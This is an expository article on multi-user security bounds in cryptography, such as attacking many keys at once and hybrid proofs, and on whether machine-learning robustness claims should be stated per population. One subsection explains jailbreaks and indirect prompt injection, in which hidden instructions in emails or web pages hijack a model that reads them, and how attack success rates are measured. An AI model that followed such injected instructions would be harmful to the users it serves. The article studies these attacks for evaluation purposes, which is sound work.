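# Multi-target and multi-user security bounds, and whether machine learning robustness should be stated per population

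## Keys, users and inputs: what a security claim is about

In cryptography, a multi-user security bound is an upper limit on an attacker's success against a system with many users, expressed as a function of the number of users. Cryptographers want such bounds because real systems hold many secret keys, and an attacker who will settle for any one of them often has far less work than one who needs a particular key. Similarly, one machine learning model may label millions of images or answer millions of people, and an attacker may care about a single case or about whichever case is weakest. Researchers mostly report robustness per input or per attempt, where robustness means how well a model holds up when somebody is trying to make it fail. Deciding whether they should report it for a whole population of targets requires some definitions. A target here is anything an attacker may try to break,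 such as a key, a user's account, an image shown to a classifier, a request to a chatbot, or a deployed model.

### Keys and exhaustive search

A secret key is a string of random bits that only the people entitled to read a message should know. A cipher such as AES, the most common algorithm for encrypting data, combines the message with the key to produce a ciphertext. Anyone who holds the key can reverse the process. Cryptographers assume the attacker knows the algorithm, so security has to depend only on keeping the key secret.

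An attacker who has a message and its encryption can always try keys until one encrypts the message to the same ciphertext. A key of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, so this exhaustive search takes 2ᵏ encryptions at worst and half that on average. It needs little memory and can be split evenly among as many machines as the attacker has. If nobody knows a faster attack, cryptographers say the cipher has k bits of security.

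Searching every possible key quickly becomes infeasible as keys get longer. In *Security levels in cryptography*, the mathematician Galbraith used the computing rate of all the world's Bitcoin-mining machines as a yardstick. At that rate, 2⁸⁰ operations take under three hours, 2¹⁰⁰ take 338 years, and 2¹²⁸, the full search for a 128-bit key, would take some 90 billion years.

Cipher designers worry about an attacker who searches only some of the keys and gets lucky, rather than one who finishes the search. Suppose the attacker guesses g bits of a k-bit key and searches only the keys that match the guess. The work falls to 2ᵏ⁻ᵍ, and the chance of success falls to 2⁻ᵍ. Time divided by success probability is still 2ᵏ. This ratio leads to a more careful definition, under which a system has k bits of security if every attacker who runs for time t and succeeds with probability ε has t/ε of at least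 2ᵏ. Cryptographers consider even an attack that works one time in a thousand disastrous. Galbraith cites a textbook by Katz and Lindell that recommends planning for t = 2⁸⁰ and ε = 2⁻⁴⁸, about one chance in 280 trillion, which together call for a 128-bit key.

An attack's chance of success can grow faster than its running time. For the best general attack on systems built on elliptic curves, the success probability grows with the square of the running time, so an attacker who stops halfway is only a quarter as likely to succeed. A security level in bits is therefore shorthand for a curve that plots success probability against running time.

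### Games, advantage and concrete bounds

An attacker can break encryption without recovering the key. Someone who can tell whether a ciphertext encrypts "yes" or "no" may have learned everything that matters. Cryptographers model such attacks with a security game, an imaginary contest with fixed rules between a referee and an attacker. The attacker can be any algorithm.

Bellare, Boldyreva and Micali, in *Public-Key Encryption in a Multi-user Setting*, published in 2000, begin with the standard game for public-key encryption, in which each user publishes one key for encrypting and keeps a second key secret for decrypting. The referee generates a fresh pair of keys and hands over the public one. The attacker submits two messages of equal length. The referee picks one of them by a hidden bit b, encrypts it and returns the ciphertext, and the attacker must name the message, answering 0 or 1.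 In a harder version for the defender, the attacker may also ask for the decryption of up to q other ciphertexts along the way. The attacker's advantage is

advantage = Pr(answer is 0 when b = 0) − Pr(answer is 0 when b = 1).

An attacker who guesses by coin toss answers 0 half the time in both cases, so their advantage is 0. An attacker who is always right has an advantage of 1, and one who is right 51% of the time, whichever message the referee picked, has an advantage of 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02.

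Bellare and colleagues move from a single attacker to the scheme as a whole by taking the maximum advantage over all attackers limited to time t and q queries. A concrete bound is an upper limit ε on that maximum, so no attacker within those limits has an advantage above ε. The probability in the bound covers the random choice of the key and the attacker's own coin tosses. It does not average over attackers, because the bound has to hold for the best one. Such a bound usually assumes that some underlying mathematical problem is hard, and it is only as reliable as that assumption.

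The game has only one recipient, which can hide a real weakness. In RSA, a public-key system, each user i publishes a large number Nᵢ. In its basic form, with exponent 3, a sender encrypts a message m as the remainder of m³ after division by Nᵢ. Recovering m from one such ciphertext appears infeasible. But if the sender sends the same m to three users, an attacker who collects the three ciphertexts can use the Chinese remainder theorem to compute the remainder of m³ after division by N₁N₂N₃. Since m is smaller than each of the three numbers, m³ is smaller than their product, so this remainder is m³ itself, and its ordinary cube root is m. The attack doesn't require a leaked key, and the single-user claim, that the message can't feasibly be recovered from a single ciphertext, remains true.

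### Robust accuracy

Machine learning researchers came to security by noticing that a classifier which labels an image correctly may mislabel it after a change too small for a person to see. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term adversarial example for any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Most of the literature studies a narrower case, a slightly altered copy of an input that the model handles correctly.

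Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, give the narrow case an exact form. Take an input x with correct label y, and a set Δ of changes that the attacker may make. A change δ from Δ succeeds if the classifier f gives x + δ any label other than y. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual Δ lets the attacker shift every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. Robust accuracy is then

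robust accuracy = share of test inputs for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ in Δ.

That line takes the worst case for each image and a plain average across images. An image is lost if even one change, out of an astronomically large set, succeeds. Gilmer and colleagues describe the result as "an expectation over the data distribution, not a worst case guarantee".

Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable for networks of realistic size, so testers run attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. They usually use AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, each run on the images the earlier ones failed to break. A better attack might break more images, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. On the public RobustBench leaderboard, one model's score fell from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% after a further attack, and another's fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.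 Measured robust accuracy reflects only the attacks that were run, whereas a cryptographic bound limits what any attacker can do, provided its assumption holds. Other methods prove lower bounds on robust accuracy, called certificates, but these are often far below the true value.

The best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard in April 2026 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. A model with ordinary training had 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% over 98 CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attack. Bunzel also observed that almost all papers in the field report the same two numbers, accuracy with and without an attacker. Neither number depends on how many inputs the attacker can choose from.

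### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and attack success rate

With chatbots there is usually no single correct label, and the attacks are different. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to produce something it is meant to refuse. In what the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, document or web page, and a model that reads the material on a user's behalf follows them. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak, is often the victim of an indirect injection.

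Testers usually summarise both with an attack success rate, or ASR. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure for jailbreaks. The tester starts with a list of harmful requests. An attack turns each request into a new prompt, for instance by adding a suffix, and the model responds. A judge, either a person or another model, marks the response as a success or a failure. The ASR is the share of successes.

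Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack success rate (ASR) is normally the share of goals, that is, of requests, on which an attack succeeds, although the name suggests a share of attacks. They also note that studies differ on whether they judge success on a request by a single attempt or by the best of several hundred. They propose treating an ASR as an estimate of the probability that the attack succeeds on a request drawn from some distribution. To specify that probability, a tester has to define what counts as success, which distribution the requests come from, and what attackers may know and what resources they may use.

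Few studies do all of that, and the omissions matter. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at the ten requests under "political activities" in a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found one clear violation of OpenAI's policy. Errors by the judge can also distort the measured ASR. In their worked example, attacks on each of two models actually succeed half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The expected ASR is still 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

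Developers report safety in much the same way, as a share of test requests. In its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran 300 election-related prompts that broke its usage policy. It reported that, without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 99.67% of them (±0.66 points), which corresponds to one failure. The margin expresses uncertainty about the average over requests of this sort and doesn't measure how likely someone is to find a failing request by looking for one.

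### Three populations and three goals

Each of these figures is an average over some population. The first population is inputs, such as all the images a classifier might see or all the requests a chatbot might get. The second is users, each with a key, an account, or an assistant that reads their mail. The third is deployments, such as the separate systems that a hospital, a bank and a school might each run. Deployments can have more in common than they appear to, because many products use a small number of underlying models. NIST warns that a weakness in one such model can affect a wide range of applications and their users.

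Attackers also differ in their goals. Some must break a chosen target, like a thief who has to pass for the owner of a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition. Others need only one success among many possible targets. Gilmer and colleagues describe a group of people banned from a building who want to get any one member past the cameras, so they can send whoever is easiest to disguise. Spammers can have either goal, since some need a particular message to get through the filter and others are content if any message does. Still other attackers want many targets, perhaps all of them, like a fraudster whose income depends on how many mailboxes an injected instruction can empty. Galbraith makes the same distinction for keys, separating the work needed to attack one user out of n from the work needed to break all n.

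Most research on classifiers has assumed the first goal, or something close to it. Gilmer and colleagues surveyed more than fifty papers on defences against small perturbations and found that in nearly all of them, the attacker starts with a randomly drawn image and may alter it but not swap it for an easier one.

A small calculation shows how much that rule matters. If a classifier has 70% robust accuracy, a realistic figure for the top of the leaderboard, each of ten independently drawn images has a 30% chance of being breakable, counting the few that the model gets wrong with no attacker present. The chance that none of the ten is breakable is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, so an attacker who can choose among them finds a breakable one 97.2% of the time.

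| Attacker's goal | Chance that the attacker can achieve it |
|---|---|
| Break one image, fixed in advance | 30% |
| Break any one of ten | 97.2% |
| Break at least five of ten | 15.0% |
| Break all ten | 0.0006% |

Choosing among the images takes this attacker little extra work. Trying them one after another and stopping at the first success takes 3.2 attacks on average, and an attacker who has a copy of the model can run them in private. To bring the chance that at least one of ten images can be attacked successfully back down to 30%, the defender would have to raise robust accuracy to 96.5%, which no model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard reaches even on unperturbed images. An attacker's chance of breaking at least one key also grows roughly in proportion to the number of keys, but it starts from something like 2⁻⁴⁸, and ten times that is still negligible.

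This calculation assumes that each image breaks or holds independently of the others. Ten consecutive frames of one video would tend to break or hold together, so the attacker's chance would be closer to 30% than to 97%. The calculation also assumes that any broken image is equally useful to the attacker, which is true for the spammer with no particular message to deliver but not for the phone thief.

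Every row of the table comes from the same classifier, with the same 70%. Its developer could publish the 70% and leave readers to work out what it means for the attackers they fear, or could make a population statement, which names the set of targets, the attacker's total budget and how many targets must fall before the attack counts. A population statement would be closer to how cryptographers include the number of users in a bound, but it would be harder to establish because images, requests and deployed models are not independent random keys. Should a robustness claim be a single figure or a population statement?

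## Why any one of many keys is easier to break than a chosen one

Cryptographers include the number of users in a security bound because of one general attack, which works on any cipher whose keys are random strings of a fixed length, even if the cipher has no flaws. The attack requires only that many people have encrypted the same message and that the attacker will accept whichever key they find first.

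### One guess against every user

Suppose U users each hold an independent random k-bit key, and each encrypts the same message, which the attacker knows. The attack then has four steps.

1. The attacker collects the U ciphertexts and stores them in a table ordered by value, noting which user each one came from.
2. The attacker guesses a key and encrypts the known message under it.
3. The attacker looks up the result in the table. If it isn't there, the guess is nobody's key, and the attacker goes back to step 2 with a new guess.
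4. If it is there, the attacker tries the guessed key on another message from the same user, because two different keys occasionally produce the same ciphertext.

Step 3 takes very little time. A ciphertext's first few bits give its place in the table, so searching a million entries takes hardly longer than searching ten.

*Breaking One Million DES Keys* (Desmedt, 1998), written in the 1980s, describes a machine for attacking many keys at once. Its target was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US government cipher from 1977 with 56-bit keys. The machine would have had 25,000 chips, each testing about a million keys a second. Each chip would use the first 20 bits of a trial ciphertext as an address in a memory with about a million slots, then compare the next four bits with the contents of that slot. This comparison would eliminate fifteen of every sixteen wrong guesses. An earlier $1 million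 design needed up to four weeks to find a single key. Desmedt put the price of the new machine at $3 million and calculated that it would find about a million keys in the same four weeks.

The chance of success follows from counting. After T different guesses, the attacker has covered a fraction T/2ᵏ of all possible keys, so that is the chance of having found any particular user's key. Since the keys are independent, the chance that all U of them have escaped is (1 − T/2ᵏ)ᵁ. Therefore

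Pr(at least one key found) = 1 − (1 − T/2ᵏ)ᵁ ≈ U·T/2ᵏ.

The approximation is close when U·T is much smaller than 2ᵏ, and it is never lower than the attacker's exact chance. When U·T equals 2ᵏ, the exact probability is about 63%. The average number of keys found is always U·T/2ᵏ, so in this case it is 1.

If a hundred people have random four-digit codes, an attacker's first hundred guesses have a 1% chance of including a particular person's code and a 63% chance of including somebody's. Loup, in *128 Bits of Security and 128 Bits of Security*, uses the formula to estimate the attacker's workload. When K keys are possible, an attacker needs about K/(N·C) encryptions to have one chance in C of finding any of N keys.

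### DES keys and 128-bit keys

Eli Biham applied this arithmetic to DES in *How to decrypt or even substitute DES-encrypted messages in 2²⁸ steps* (2003, based on a 1996 technical report). If 2²⁸ keys are in use, about 268 million, an attacker who makes 2²⁸ guesses has U·T = 2⁵⁶ and can expect to find one key. Finding a chosen DES key takes 2⁵⁵ guesses on average, about 134 million times as many.

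According to Rambus, a machine from 1998 was testing more than 92 billion DES keys a second when it found the key in a public challenge. At that rate, a search of every DES key takes nine days, and 2²⁸ guesses take three thousandths of a second. The table of ciphertexts would fill about two gigabytes. The attacker's main difficulty is collecting messages encrypted under 268 million different keys, although U counts keys, not people, and one person may use a new key for every session. Biham pointed out that an attacker could recover some keys while they were still in use and then replace a bank's message with an order to pay the attacker.

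Biham also concluded that when a cipher encrypts each block of a message separately, its theoretical strength can't exceed the square root of the number of possible keys. This is because an attacker can collect ciphertexts under 2ᵏᐟ² different keys and make 2ᵏᐟ² guesses, where k is the key length in bits. For triple DES, a strengthened version of DES with a 168-bit key, the limit is 2⁸⁴. But to reach it, an attacker would need messages encrypted under 2⁸⁴ different keys, about 19 septillion, and no real system has that many. In practice, the saving depends on how many keys the attacker can collect messages from.

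Suppose 2⁴⁰ users each have a 128-bit key. That is 1.1 trillion keys, more than a hundred for every person alive. An attacker can expect to find the first key after about 2⁸⁸ guesses. The world's Bitcoin-mining machines, which Galbraith uses as a yardstick, could make that many guesses in about a month, but would need 90 billion years to try every possible key.

The change is just as large for an attacker who can perform fewer operations. With 2⁸⁰ operations, an attacker's chance of finding one chosen 128-bit key is 2⁻⁴⁸, which Katz and Lindell's textbook allows. Against 2⁴⁰ such keys, the same attacker has a 2⁻⁸ chance, or one in 256, of finding at least one.

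The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein has argued since 2005 that standards bodies overlook the advantage of attacking many keys at once. *Break a dozen secret keys, get a million more for free* (Bernstein, 2015) compared two of NIST's decisions. NIST had ruled out using 160-bit elliptic-curve keys after 2010, and breaking one of those takes about 2⁸⁰ operations. It continued to recommend 128-bit AES keys, although 2⁸⁰ operations will also break one AES key out of 2⁴⁸. When the cryptographer Yehuda Lindell discussed whether 128 bits were enough for high-security applications, Bernstein (2022) replied with an attack that makes 2⁹⁸ guesses on 2⁴⁰ AES keys and would break about a thousand of them. Bernstein called the attack feasible. It would take the Bitcoin machines about 85 years, so it is feasible only for an attacker who has far more computing power than that or can wait for decades.

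### Message authentication with 80-bit keys

The same attack works on message authentication codes, or MACs, which protect messages from tampering. The sender uses a secret key shared with the receiver to compute a short tag from each message. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the tags differ. Anyone who learns the key can forge messages that the receiver will accept.

*Another Look at Tightness* (Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar, 2011) describes an attack on MACs that always give the same tag for the same message and key. In its example, about a million (2²⁰) users each have an 80-bit key. The attacker asks every user for the tag of one fixed message and stores the tags in a table. The attacker then computes the message's tag under one guessed key after another, looking for a match in the table, and can expect to find one user's key after about 2⁶⁰ computations. Chatterjee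 and colleagues judged this feasible at the time because the work divides easily among many machines. According to Bernstein, the attack applies to a fully NIST-compliant version of HMAC, a widely used MAC.

Bernstein calculated how many of 2²⁰ cipher keys, each 80 bits long, an attacker finds on average. The numbers are the same for MAC keys. The two middle columns below follow from the formula.

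| Guesses | Chance of finding one chosen key | Chance of finding at least one of 2²⁰ | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁵⁰ | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 2⁶⁰ | 1 in a million | 63% | 1 |
| 2⁷⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | practically certain | 1,000 |
| 2⁸⁰ | certain | certain | all, about a million |

At the speed of the 1998 machine, 2⁶⁰ guesses would take about five months, and 2⁸⁰ would take more than 400,000 years.

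If a MAC is secure for one user, a designer can prove that it is also secure for many, but the usual proof gives a weaker guarantee for many users. Chatterjee and colleagues concluded that if the designer ignores this difference when choosing the key length, users get less security than intended. In the example, a system meant to have 80 bits of security has 60 against an attacker who will accept any one of the keys. By the same formula, keeping s bits of security among U users requires a key of s + log₂U bits, which is 100 bits here. They found similar shortfalls in network authentication protocols, and their results made them doubt the practical value of proofs that lose so much security.

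### Two sources of the saving

The attack takes little computation because one encryption tests a guess against every user, and a match with any user counts as a success. For random keys, an attacker with only one of these advantages does much worse.

A burglar who wants to open any one of a hundred safes with random four-digit codes has to dial each code on each safe separately. Each try has about one chance in 10,000 of working, so having a hundred safes doesn't reduce the number of tries. The burglar does better to stay with one safe, where every failed code narrows the search and the average is 5,000 tries. Trying each new code on all hundred safes takes nearly twice as many.

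Having many safes to choose from does help the burglar if each safe locks permanently after three wrong codes. The burglar then has a 0.03% chance of opening a single safe, but about a 3% chance of opening at least one of a hundred. Each try takes the same effort, but the burglar gets up to 300 tries instead of three.

Testing each guess against everyone at once doesn't help an attacker who needs one particular person's key. The other entries in the table are irrelevant, so the chance of success after T guesses is still T/2ᵏ. Testing everyone at once helps an attacker who wants all the keys, because one search of the key space then replaces a million, as it would have with Desmedt's machine.

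To find a first key U times faster, an attacker needs both the freedom to choose a target and work that counts against many targets at once. The attacker in the ten-image example had only the freedom to choose, since each image required its own attack. That attacker still did well because some images are easier to break than others, while random keys are all equally hard. The U·T/2ᵏ formula therefore can't simply be applied to classifiers or chatbots. Researchers have to measure whether one piece of work can count against many of their inputs.

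Extra users don't always help an attacker, and elliptic-curve keys are an example. An elliptic-curve public key is a point on a curve, and an attacker can add known random amounts to it to make as many disguised versions of the key as they like. Solving any one of these reveals the original. The best attack on a single key already uses this trick, so it has a huge supply of targets even with one user. Bernstein calculates that finding the first of a million 160-bit elliptic-curve keys takes about 2⁸⁰ operations, the same as finding a single key. An 80-bit cipher key also takes about 2⁸⁰ operations to break on its own, but finding the first of a million takes 2⁶⁰. Two systems with the same advertised security level can therefore offer very different protection to a large population.

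### What the attack needs and what removes it

The attack needs a test that works for every user. In the basic version, this is a message they have all encrypted. In *Dan Bernstein has a new blog entry on key breaking*, a reply on a cryptography mailing list, Huitema doubted that attackers can often predict the text. Desmedt had thought such predictions realistic, because letters contain stock phrases such as "Yours Sincerely" and a DES attacker needs only eight predictable bytes. File formats and network protocols also begin with fixed headers. With a MAC, an attacker who can get users to tag a message of the attacker's choice doesn't have to predict anything.

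A table of 2⁴⁰ AES ciphertexts takes up about 18 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks. Looking things up in it 2⁸⁸ times is harder than storing it, because reading from a large memory takes much longer than an encryption on a specialised chip. *The Full Cost of Cryptanalytic Attacks* counts all the resources an attack uses, and shows that counting only processor steps underestimates what many attacks require.

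In *Understanding brute force*, Bernstein describes a standard way to avoid most of the lookups. Each processor starts from a guessed key, encrypts the common message, uses the ciphertext as its next guess, and continues until it reaches a ciphertext with some rare feature, such as a long run of zeros. It reports only that endpoint. The attacker builds a similar chain from each user's ciphertext. If a user's chain and a processor's chain share an endpoint, the attacker retraces the processor's chain to see whether it passed through the user's ciphertext. If it did, the guess that produced that ciphertext is probably the user's key. Bernstein estimates that such a machine costs about as much to build and run as one that attacks a single key, with a slightly lower chance of finding each key.

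Peter (2014), in *matching AES security*, a discussion on an internet-standards mailing list, noted that Bernstein's machine needed some four billion search circuits and about 70 billion inputs, and was "not overly concerned". Loup quotes Bernstein's figures for a machine of that size attacking 2¹⁰ keys. After 2⁶⁴ encryptions on each circuit, it has about one chance in four million of finding at least one of the keys. That is about a thousand times the chance of finding a chosen key, though whether it is acceptable depends on what the keys protect.

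The calculation also assumes independent keys. If a manufacturer puts the same key in a million devices, an attacker is no more likely to find it than if there were only one device, but finding it breaks all million. The formula also doesn't fit keys that people choose, such as passwords, because some are much easier to guess than others.

Defenders can use longer keys. Each extra bit halves the attacker's chance, so 40 extra bits cancel the effect of 2⁴⁰ users. With 256-bit keys and 2⁴⁰ users, even Bernstein's attack of 2⁹⁸ guesses has a 2⁻¹¹⁸ chance of finding a key.

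Designers can also make sure that no two users encrypt the same input, for instance by mixing a large random number into each message. Even an attacker who knows these numbers has to repeat the encryption for every user. A counter that starts at zero for everyone doesn't work, because every user's first message then gets the same number. Password systems use the same idea when they store a random "salt" with each password, which also defeats tables that an attacker has computed in advance.

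Bernstein prefers longer keys because he thinks random numbers in messages add more overhead than people usually admit and achieve less. Making the inputs different only reduces the attacker's chance of success to T/2ᵏ, the chance of breaking a single key, while a longer key lowers that chance as well.

### When the victim is random

An attacker who finds a key this way can't choose whose it is. It might belong to a central bank or to a device that no one uses anymore. If most keys are worthless to the attacker, a bound that counts every user overstates the danger.

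The formula can account for this objection. If only a fraction p of the keys are useful, the attacker effectively has p·U targets, and finding the first useful key takes about 2ᵏ/(p·U) guesses. Suppose one key in a thousand is useful among 2⁴⁰ users with 128-bit keys. The attacker then needs about 2⁹⁸ guesses, which would take the Bitcoin machines 85 years, instead of 2⁸⁸ guesses, which would take them a month. That is a thousand times more work, but still about half a billion times less than finding one chosen key. The attacker must also be able to tell which keys are useful, which is easy if the table records who sent each message.

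Bernstein quotes Robert Silverman, who wrote in 2000 that it makes no sense to spend $10 million on a key that will bring in $10,000. Bernstein answers that attackers don't always weigh costs against benefits, and that such comparisons tend to use the wrong cost. An attacker who works on many keys together should divide the total cost by the number of keys found. For 2⁴⁰ AES users, this comes to about 2⁸⁸ guesses per key, far fewer than it would take to break one key on its own.

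Bernstein also points out that it is hard to know in advance how much an attacker will gain from a break. A single forged message may seem harmless but may give the attacker complete control of a critical computer. An attacker who wants to get into a company's network may not care which employee's key they break, because any of them gives enough access to reach the rest of the network.

For this attacker, U counts only the keys that open that company's network. If 8,192 employees each hold a 128-bit key, finding the first key takes about 2¹¹⁵ guesses, or 11 million years on the Bitcoin machines. A criminal who would settle for access to any company's network has a much larger U and needs correspondingly fewer guesses.

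## How multi-user bounds are stated, and when the number of users matters

The formula in the last section describes only key search, but a multi-user bound has to hold for every attack, including unknown ones. To prove such a bound, cryptographers need a security game with many users.

### A game with many users

Bellare and colleagues built this game by extending the single-user game for public-key encryption. The referee generates key pairs for U users, publishes all the public keys and picks one hidden bit b. The attacker can then choose any user and submit two messages of equal length. The referee encrypts the first message if b is 0 or the second if b is 1, using that user's key, and returns the result. The attacker may do this up to q times per user, choosing each new pair after seeing the earlier answers, and then guesses b. The advantage is defined as before.

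The bit b is the same for every user, so the game covers attacks that exploit related messages, without anyone having to list in advance which relations might be dangerous. To see one unknown message encrypted to three users, the attacker submits the same pair to all three. To see a message and an altered copy encrypted to two users, the attacker submits a pair to one and the altered pair to the other.

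### The hybrid argument

The basic theorem is that

multi-user advantage ≤ U · q · single-user advantage,

where the attackers on the two sides run for almost the same time. The proof is a hybrid argument, which moves from one version of the game to another in small steps. It is easiest to follow when each user receives only one message, so that q is 1.

1. Imagine U + 1 games, numbered from 0 to U. In game j, the referee encrypts the second message for users 1 to j and the first message for everyone else. Game 0 is then the real game with b = 0, and game U is the real game with b = 1.
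2. Let Pⱼ be the probability that the attacker answers 0 in game j. The multi-user advantage is P₀ − P_U, which is the sum of the U gaps (P₀ − P₁), (P₁ − P₂) and so on. The average gap is therefore the multi-user advantage divided by U.
3. Games j − 1 and j differ only in which message user j's ciphertext contains. Anyone who can tell these two games apart has learned something about a single user's ciphertext.
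4. Now construct a single-user attacker that uses the multi-user attacker as a subroutine. It receives one public key from its own referee, picks j at random and assigns that key to user j. It generates the other users' keys itself, and encrypts the second message for users before j and the first for users after j. It passes user j's pair to its referee, and at the end it repeats the multi-user attacker's answer.
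5. If the referee's bit is 0, the multi-user attacker has been playing game j − 1, and if the bit is 1, game j. The single-user attacker's advantage is therefore the average gap. This can't exceed the single-user bound, so the multi-user advantage can't exceed U times that bound.

When each of the U users receives q messages, each imaginary game differs from the previous one in a single message. This leaves U·q gaps between consecutive games, which gives the factor of U·q in the theorem.

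Step 4 relies on three assumptions. The users' keys must be independent, or the keys that the single-user attacker generates would look different from real ones. The single-user attacker must also know both messages in every pair, which it does because the multi-user attacker supplies them. Bellare and colleagues warn that inventing the other users and their keys isn't enough. Without knowing the message, the single-user attacker couldn't produce a related ciphertext for a second user. Finally, the multi-user attacker must not be able to demand user j's secret key, because the single-user attacker doesn't have it.

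Basic RSA is consistent with the theorem, even though an attacker can break it by collecting three encryptions of the same message. Under a given key, it always encrypts a message to the same ciphertext, so an attacker in the single-user game already has advantage 1, because they can encrypt both messages and see which result matches the challenge ciphertext.

The factor can be very large. Suppose a scheme's single-user advantage is at most 2⁻⁶⁰, about one in a quintillion. With a billion (2³⁰) users who each receive a million (2²⁰) messages, the factor is 2⁵⁰, so the theorem guarantees only that the multi-user advantage is at most 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand.

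### When the loss is real

The loss factor of a proof like this is the number by which the bound worsens. Cryptographers call a proof tight if its loss factor is a small constant, such as 2. They also call a bound tight if some attack comes close to reaching it. A loose proof may reflect a real weakness, or it may only mean that nobody has found a better argument.

For ciphers, the weakness is real, because key search against U users succeeds about U times as often as against one. Bellare and colleagues showed that public-key encryption can also lose the full factor of U·q. Starting from any secure scheme, they construct another whose single-user advantage is at most about 1/(U·q) but whose multi-user advantage is at least 0.6. A scheme that sends each message unencrypted with probability 1/(U·q) has this effect. An attacker who watches one message will almost certainly see nothing useful,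 but one who watches all U·q has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one unencrypted.

Real ciphers can have a similar defect. *Analyzing Multi-Key Security Degradation* (Luykx, Mennink and Paterson, 2017) discusses Midori64, a cipher with 128-bit keys of which 2³² are weak. An attacker can recognise a weak key with one query and then recover it with about 2¹⁶ computations. Any one user's key has a 2⁻⁹⁶ chance of being weak. With 65,536 users, the chance that at least one key is weak rises to 2⁻⁸⁰, while the attacker's computation only doubles. The attacker checks each user with one query and then works only on recovering a weak key, whereas key search tests each guess against every user.

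### Discrete logarithms

Extra users don't help an attacker against elliptic-curve keys, because anyone can turn one key into many that look like different users' keys. The same trick gives a proof for the discrete logarithm problem, on which those keys rely. The problem uses a group with a prime number p of elements, such as the points on a suitable elliptic curve, and a fixed element g that generates the group. A user picks a secret number x and publishes X = gˣ. An attacker breaks the key by finding x from X.

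Suppose someone has an algorithm that, given U such public keys, finds the secret number behind any one of them with probability ε. The following procedure uses it to break a single chosen key X.

1. Pick random numbers r₁ to r_U and compute Xᵢ = X·g^(rᵢ) for each.
2. Give the U results to the algorithm. Each Xᵢ is a uniformly random element, independent of the rest, so the list looks exactly like the keys of U unrelated users.
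3. If the algorithm returns the secret number xᵢ behind one of them, compute x = xᵢ − rᵢ, taking the remainder after division by p.

A toy example uses g = 2 and remainders after division by 23, so the powers of g form a group of 11 elements. Suppose X is 13 and the random number is 6. Since 2⁶ leaves remainder 18, the disguised key is the remainder of 13 × 18, which is 4. The algorithm finds that 4 = 2², so x is 2 − 6 = −4, which is equivalent to 7 because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps. As a check, 2⁷ is 128, which leaves remainder 13.

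The procedure succeeds with the same probability ε and takes little extra time, so breaking any one of U keys can't be much easier than breaking a chosen one. This property is called random self-reducibility, which means that a solver for random instances of the problem can solve any particular instance. The argument requires all users to share the same group, and it requires a way to disguise a key without knowing the key, which nobody knows how to do for AES.

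Bellare and colleagues used a related property to improve the bound for El Gamal encryption, which relies on a close relative of the discrete logarithm problem. Their general theorem gives a multi-user advantage of at most 2·U·q times the advantage against that underlying problem. The improved proof reduces this factor to 2 and adds a negligible term to the bound. For Cramer–Shoup, a scheme that also resists attackers who can get other ciphertexts decrypted, they removed the number of users from the bound but not the number of messages per user. In both cases, the factor of U came from the general proof and didn't correspond to any attack.

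### Separating the cipher from the way it is used

The same question matters for AES-GCM. Luykx and colleagues reported that it was protecting more than 70% of connections over TLS, the protocol behind secure web browsing. AES encrypts one 16-byte block at a time. GCM is a mode of operation, a method for using a cipher on longer messages, and it adds a tag that lets the receiver detect tampering.

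A security proof for AES-GCM has two parts. The first bounds the advantage an attacker would have if GCM used an ideal cipher, one that shuffles all possible blocks at random. The second adds the attacker's advantage in telling AES apart from that ideal cipher. With one key, the first part is about σ²/2¹²⁸, where σ is the number of blocks the attacker sees. The σ is squared because a cipher never maps two different blocks to the same output, whereas random outputs would eventually repeat, and the number of pairs that might repeat grows with the square of the number of blocks.

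The hybrid argument multiplies this part of the bound by the number of keys. Luykx and colleagues noticed that no known attack matched this increase, and they proved that the factor is unnecessary when an attacker always does at least as well by continuing with the key they have queried most as by switching to another. GCM with an ideal cipher meets this condition, but ciphers with weak keys don't, because an attacker who learns that one key is strong should move on to the next.

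Suppose an attacker sees 2⁵⁰ blocks in all, from users with about a million (2²⁰) different keys. The hybrid argument gives a bound of 2⁻⁸ for the GCM part. The bound of Luykx and colleagues is 2⁻²⁸, the same as for one key. If each key encrypts an equal share of the data, the bound falls to about 2⁻⁴⁸, because pairs of blocks under different keys don't add to it.

The second part of the bound, for AES itself, still grows with the number of keys because an attacker can still search for them. Luykx and colleagues showed that the part for the mode does not also grow with the number of users.

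### Attackers who obtain some of the keys

In the games so far, all users keep their keys secret. Real attackers steal some keys and then attack the remaining users, and proofs that allow for this are harder to make tight.

The simplest proof guesses which user the attacker will eventually break, connects that user to the single-user game and generates everyone else's keys itself, so it can hand over any key except that user's. The guess is right one time in U, so the loss factor is U. *On the Adaptive Security of MACs and PRFs* (Morgan, Pass and Shi, 2020) examines whether another proof could achieve a much smaller loss factor for message authentication codes (MACs). It considers MACs that use no randomness and keep no memory between messages, as is true of almost all practical MACs, and lets the attacker decide whose key to take next as the attack proceeds.

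They found that any black-box proof from a standard assumption has a loss factor that grows at least in proportion to √U, where U is the number of users. A black-box proof turns an attacker into an algorithm for some hard problem, using the attacker only as a subroutine. With a billion users, √U is about 32,000, so ignoring constants, such a proof loses at least about 15 bits of security, compared with about 30 for the guessing proof.

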